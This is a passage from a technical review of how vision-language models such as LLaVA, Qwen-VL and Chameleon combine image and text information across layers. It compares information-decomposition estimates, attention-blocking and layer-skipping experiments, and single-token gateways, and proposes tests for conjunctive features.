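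The method partly causes the late start. Because the procedure gives low-scoring options equal probability, a layer that the lens can't decode will seem to contain no information.

Another, simpler possible explanation for the final jump is that the last layer makes the text-only run less certain. As in the final-answer results, synergy here is roughly the joint information minus what the text-only run provides. Suppose image and text jointly provide 1.5 bits in both of the last two layers, while the text-only run provides 1.2 bits in the first of them and 0.4 in the second. Synergy then rises from 0.3 to 1.1 bits, even though the run with both inputs provides the same amount of information in both layers. Plotting the information from each run separately would show whether this happens.

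Fang and colleagues found the same late shift towards synergy in vision-language models on MMStar and MMMU, but they used the same kind of estimator, so their result doesn't rule out this explanation.

### When synergy appears in training

Xiu and colleagues also reran LLaVA-1.5's two-stage training and saved four versions of the model in each stage. The first stage updates only the connector between the vision encoder and the language model. The second, called visual instruction tuning, also updates the language model, using examples of instructions and questions about images.

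Synergy stayed close to zero throughout the first stage and rose during the second. It became the largest term in the 7-billion-parameter model, but in the 13-billion-parameter model text-unique information grew more than synergy did.

The rise in synergy suggests that the model learns to combine image and question during instruction tuning. However, text-unique information was also close to zero in the first stage. This is odd because the language model, Vicuna, was already trained, and Kim and colleagues found that it answered more than half of a set of text-only exam questions correctly. A likely reason is that the model gave the option letters little probability before instruction tuning, in which case the equal-probability rule would hide any ability to answer the questions. Some of the rise in synergy could then come from the model learning the answer format.

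Palacios and colleagues tested the second stage in a different way, by letting only some of the language model's layers learn. They report performance relative to full training, averaged over 20 benchmarks:

| Model | Layers that learned | Performance | Performance when the other layers learned instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 6–16 of 0–31 | 98.9% | 93.7% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-4B | 8–25 of 0–35 | 100.4% | 98.0% |

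Training only the middle layers matched or nearly matched full training. Its advantage over training only the outer layers was larger on benchmarks where models lose more accuracy without the image (rank correlation of about 0.5). Training only the outer layers still worked fairly well, so the middle layers are the best place for this learning but not the only possible one.

### Sight and sound

Fang and colleagues also traced their decomposition of video and sound through the layers, keeping the question in every run. Video-unique information appeared first, while sound-unique information and the synergy between video and sound became prominent only in later layers.

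They then kept the clip and changed only the question, from "Is the violin playing the high pitch?" to "Which instrument is being played?" The second question depends less on combining sight and sound. Synergy in the late layers fell considerably, while the earlier curves for video and sound changed little.

How video and sound combine therefore seems to depend on the question, and the three-way term of the eight-run design measures this dependence. But changing the question also changes the answer options, and Fang and colleagues present this pair as an illustration. A stronger test would use many pairs of questions with the same answer options.

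### From vision-unique to language-unique information

In *How Vision Becomes Language*, Wu, Zhang and Zhou (2026) reached almost the opposite conclusion about the last layer. They studied LLaVA-1.5-7B and LLaVA-1.6-7B on six types of question from GQA, including attributes, categories and spatial relations, with at least 900 examples of each type. At every layer, they averaged the vectors at the image tokens and, separately, those at the question tokens. They used these two averages as the sources and the logit of the correct answer as the target.

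Vision-unique information peaked in the first two layers and then declined. Language-unique information rose sharply from around layer 19 and made up about 82% of the total by the end. Wu and colleagues conclude that the model translates visual evidence into language and then reasons in language. They put synergy below 2%, but in their results for LLaVA-1.5 it averages 1.28 of 22.28 bits (5.7%) and reaches 11% for questions about categories.

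The numbers themselves are hard to accept. For a single target with a Gaussian distribution, the information is

I = −½ log₂(1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the target and the best prediction of it. The average language-unique term of 18 bits would require a prediction that leaves only one part in 69 billion of the variation unexplained. They also define redundancy by minimum mutual information, which should leave the weaker source with no unique information, yet both sources have some in most of the results. Wu and colleagues themselves advise caution about the absolute values, and only the broad trends seem usable.

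Wu and colleagues blocked the question tokens in LLaVA-1.6 from attending to the image in all 32 layers. For spatial relations, vision-unique information rose by 18%, which they interpret as visual evidence trapped in the image tokens. Language-unique information also rose, from 21.48 to 23.14 bits. If it consisted mainly of transferred visual evidence, it should have fallen, because question tokens that can't attend to the image have hardly any way to receive that evidence. They explain the rise as costly compensation, but it could equally mean that language-unique information mostly reflects the wording of the question, or that the estimates are unreliable.

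### One computation, four labels

Both research teams studied LLaVA-1.5-7B, so the choice of model can't explain why one found high synergy at the end of the network and the other found mostly language-unique information there. Their tasks differed, but their different definitions of the sources are enough to produce the disagreement.

Suppose half of the photographs show a red car and half a blue one, and the question is always "What colour is the car?" The answer carries 1 bit. The model copies the colour from the image tokens to the question tokens and then answers correctly. The table shows how many bits each source provides about the answer:

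| Sources | Image source | Text source | Both | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original inputs, question kept in the image-only run | 1 | 0 | 1 | Image-unique |
| Original inputs, question replaced with noise | 0 | 0 | 1 | Synergy |
| Late vectors, colour still readable at the image tokens | 1 | 1 | 1 | Redundant |
| Late vectors, colour no longer readable there | 0 | 1 | 1 | Language-unique |

The model does the same thing in every row. Xiu and colleagues used the definition in the second row, while Wu and colleagues used the vectors inside the model, as in the last two rows. By the late layers, the vectors at the question tokens can already contain image content, so "language-unique" can include evidence from the photograph. Neither label shows whether any feature needs both inputs.

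### Where image content reaches the text

Interventions can follow the image content more directly. Palacios and colleagues used two on LLaVA-1.5-7B, LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-4B and InternVL2-8B. The first blocks attention from text tokens to image tokens in a range of layers. The second, layer skipping, does the same and also copies the image vectors unchanged from the start of the range to its end, so the model can't process the image in those layers either. They averaged performance over six benchmarks, on a scale where the intact model scores 1 and a model without image tokens in any layer scores 0.

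Skipping the first six layers left performance above 0.9 in all three models, while skipping about the first half reduced it to the level the models reach without an image. Skipping only five layers at a time did the most damage around layer 8 in LLaVA, layer 12 in InternVL2 and layer 16 in OneVision, and did little harm at the very start or end.

Comparing the two interventions separates image processing from the transfer of image information to the text. In OneVision, blocking attention between layers 6 and 12 had no effect, while skipping those layers did great damage. The model was still processing the image there and had not yet passed much to the text. In LLaVA, processing and transfer happened at the same time.

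*Where Does Vision Meet Language?* (2026) seems to disagree about the early layers. In seven models, masking the image tokens in shallow layers sharply reduced accuracy, while masking them beyond layers 18 to 20 made little difference. The results probably differ because layer skipping still passes the image on to later layers, whereas masking it early removes it from those layers too. *Line of Sight* found a similar limit in LLaVA-Next. Setting the image tokens to zero in early layers ruined the model's descriptions, but doing so after layer 12 had a negligible effect on their coherence. Coherence is a lenient measure, since a coherent description can still be wrong.

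Palacios and colleagues also gave the model the same question with either a photograph or a caption of the same scene, and compared the vectors at the last prompt token. After instruction tuning, the two kinds of prompt produced the most similar patterns in the middle layers. We would expect this from features that either a picture or a caption can activate. It isn't evidence for features that need image and question together, because both prompts included the question.

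The measurements on LLaVA-1.5-7B, which has 32 layers, can now be put in order:

| Measurement | Approximate layer |
|---|---|
| Skipping five layers of image processing does the most damage | 8 |
| Photographs and captions produce similar patterns | 6–13 |
| A linear probe matches the full model's accuracy | 14 |
| Language-unique information begins to surge | 19 |
| Synergy jumps in the logit-lens analysis | Last |

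The results are compatible if each measurement captures a different step. On this reading, the image content reaches the text first, the answer becomes available soon after, and the model formats it for output at the end. The last two rows provide the least evidence about where image and text combine.

### Two routes to the answer

The image can influence the answer directly, when the last token attends to the image tokens, or indirectly, when the question tokens pick up image content and pass it to the last token. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (Salazar, Frank and colleagues, 2026) found that models use both routes, depending on the task.

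They ran Qwen3-VL-4B on two images with the same question but different answers. They then copied the vectors at the image tokens, the question tokens or the last token from the second run into the first, and measured

restoration = (p_patched − p_first) / (p_second − p_first)

where each p is the probability of the second image's answer. If it is 0.02 in the first run, 0.92 in the second and 0.65 after copying, restoration is 0.63/0.90, or 70%.

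When they copied the question tokens in every layer, the image tokens supported one answer and the question tokens the other. The table gives the share of predictions that followed the question tokens:

| Task | Drawings of simple shapes | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Name the object | 0% | 3.3% |
| Give the position of one object relative to another | 98.0% | 91.4% |
| Give an object's position in the picture | 0% | 89.9% |

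The model took information about objects directly from the image tokens but got information about spatial relations through the question. Information about an object's position in the picture took either route, depending on the images. Salazar and colleagues suggest that in a photograph with many objects, the model first has to find the one the question names.

When the prompt listed the possible answers, the question tokens also began to carry information about which object was in the picture, although accuracy hardly changed. The main findings held in InternVL3.5, LLaVA-1.5 and larger versions of Qwen3-VL.

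These results also explain an earlier disagreement, which Salazar and colleagues recount. Neo and colleagues had found a direct route for recognising objects, while Zhang and colleagues had found that visual information always passes through the question. Both had relied on blocking attention. When Salazar and colleagues disrupted the direct route, models could switch to the one through the question and keep their performance. The two routes then work like the inputs of an OR gate, so blocking one can make it look unimportant, and the model's behaviour afterwards may not be its normal behaviour. The same caution applies to the layer ranges of Palacios and colleagues, because blocking five layers will underestimate their role if the transfer can also happen elsewhere.

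### Which words take up the image

Testa, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *From Vision to Language*, asked which parts of a prompt receive the visual content. They gave Qwen2.5-VL 7B and LLaVA-OneVision 7B short videos with two Italian descriptions that differed in one detail, such as whether a girl walks on a carpet or on a path. They blocked attention to the video from one part of the text at a time, in all layers at once. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points:

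| Text that can't attend to the video | Qwen, spatial | Qwen, causal | LLaVA, spatial | LLaVA, causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction ("Choose the correct description") | +0.06 | −0.81 | −0.56 | −0.31 |
| Option A | −5.00 | −7.87 | −7.87 | −8.75 |
| Option B | −2.62 | −4.87 | −6.50 | −8.50 |
| Instruction and both options | −11.75 | −15.50 | −10.63 | −12.56 |
| Answer | −0.37 | +0.25 | −1.38 | +0.19 |

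Adding the video to the text raised accuracy by 13 to 19 points. Blocking the instruction and both options removed more than four fifths of that gain in every column, so most of the useful visual content reached the answer through the options. This fits the finding that a list of possible answers favours the indirect route.

Among the words in the options, blocking the nouns usually had one of the largest effects. Verbs mattered more when the descriptions differed in the order of events. In LLaVA-OneVision, blocking the words that distinguished the two descriptions often caused the largest losses. Differences between word classes may partly reflect how many tokens each class contains, since blocking more tokens cuts more connections.

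The results on the order of events are the least reliable. Accuracy was 43% and 44% when the models scored whole sentences, below the 50% expected by chance, but 77% and 73% when they answered with a letter. With sentence scoring, Qwen was right for 13% of captions containing "while", and it did no better than it had without the video. The models seem to score certain wordings low regardless of what the video shows.

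Testa and colleagues also report layer-by-layer curves, where the effects of blocking appear mostly in the middle and late layers. Since they blocked every layer at once and read the results with the logit lens, the curves show at which layer the damage becomes visible in the output format, but can't show at which layer information from the video reached the answer options.

### Models with a single-token gateway

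In some models, almost all image content passes through one position. Serra, Ortu and colleagues (2024), in *The Narrow Gate*, studied the special token that marks the end of the image. They compared Chameleon and Emu3, which developers trained from scratch to produce both images and text, with four models that build on an existing language model. They blocked the text from attending either to the end-of-image token or to all the other image tokens:

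| Model and task | Intact | End-of-image token blocked | Other image tokens blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon-7B, questions | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Chameleon-7B, captions | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.27 |
| Emu3, questions | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Emu3, captions | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| LLaVA-OneVision, questions | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| LLaVA-OneVision, captions | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.01 |

In Chameleon, losing this one token did more damage than losing all the others. The same is true of Emu3 for captions but not for questions. The token hardly matters in LLaVA-OneVision or the other three models that build on a language model (Pixtral, Janus and VILA-U).

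Serra and colleagues also copied the token's vector from a picture of one animal into a run with a picture of another. The second run then favoured the first animal in about 90% of cases in Chameleon and 75% in Emu3. In LLaVA-OneVision, the copy had no measurable effect.

The gateway token comes after the image and before the question, so the causal mask prevents it from attending to the question. Its features can therefore depend only on the image, however important they are for the answer, and any conjunctive feature has to come later in the sequence. The token's position may also explain why blocking it lowers Chameleon's score by about half on questions but by over 90% on captions. The token summarizes the image without access to the question, so its summary can't include every detail someone might ask about, and the question tokens may have to get some details directly from the image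 tokens.

Serra and colleagues suggest three causes of the gateway: learning to generate images, training from scratch, and an image encoder that captures local detail more than meaning. Learning to generate images can't be enough on its own, since Janus and VILA-U also do so and have no gateway. Chameleon and Emu3 share all three properties, so comparing the models can't show which of the other two matters. When the researchers blocked the gateway token during further training, other image tokens gradually took over its role.

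### Where conjunctive features should lie

These findings predict where conjunctive features will appear. If the image comes before the text, there should be none at the image tokens or at an end-of-image gateway. For spatial relations and for questions with a list of options, the first conjunctive features should appear at the question or option tokens, in the layers where image content reaches them (roughly layers 6 to 16 in LLaVA-1.5-7B). When a model names an object by the direct route, they should appear only at the last token.

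A conjunction can form once image content reaches a question token, but this isn't guaranteed. If the token's vector is just the sum of a text part and an image part, J is still zero. J becomes nonzero if, for example, the question determines which image tokens attention reads.

The available evidence on features doesn't test this prediction. In *Line of Sight*, the share of latents that raters labelled "multimodal" grew between layers 8 and 24 of LLaVA-Next, but a latent must be active at the image tokens to get that label, and a conjunctive latent is inactive there.

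The same study found that directions derived from text, when added at the image tokens, steered the model no better than random directions, while directions derived from images worked well. Where the image tokens still influence the output, the model therefore seems to represent their content differently from text, and a latent that covers both may be useful mainly at later positions.

Yang and colleagues and Xu and colleagues reported multimodal features and neurons in late layers, but their studies also did not distinguish joint dependence (AND) from either-or dependence (OR). Qin and colleagues recorded all four runs, but for attention heads rather than features.

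No feature-level study appears to have computed interaction terms layer by layer. A direct test could compare two tasks in one model, naming objects and judging spatial relations. At each layer, the researcher would count the latents with a reliably positive interaction at the question tokens and at the last token. The text baseline would be another question of the same form. If the two-route account is right, conjunctive latents should appear at the question tokens when the model judges spatial relations but not when it names objects.
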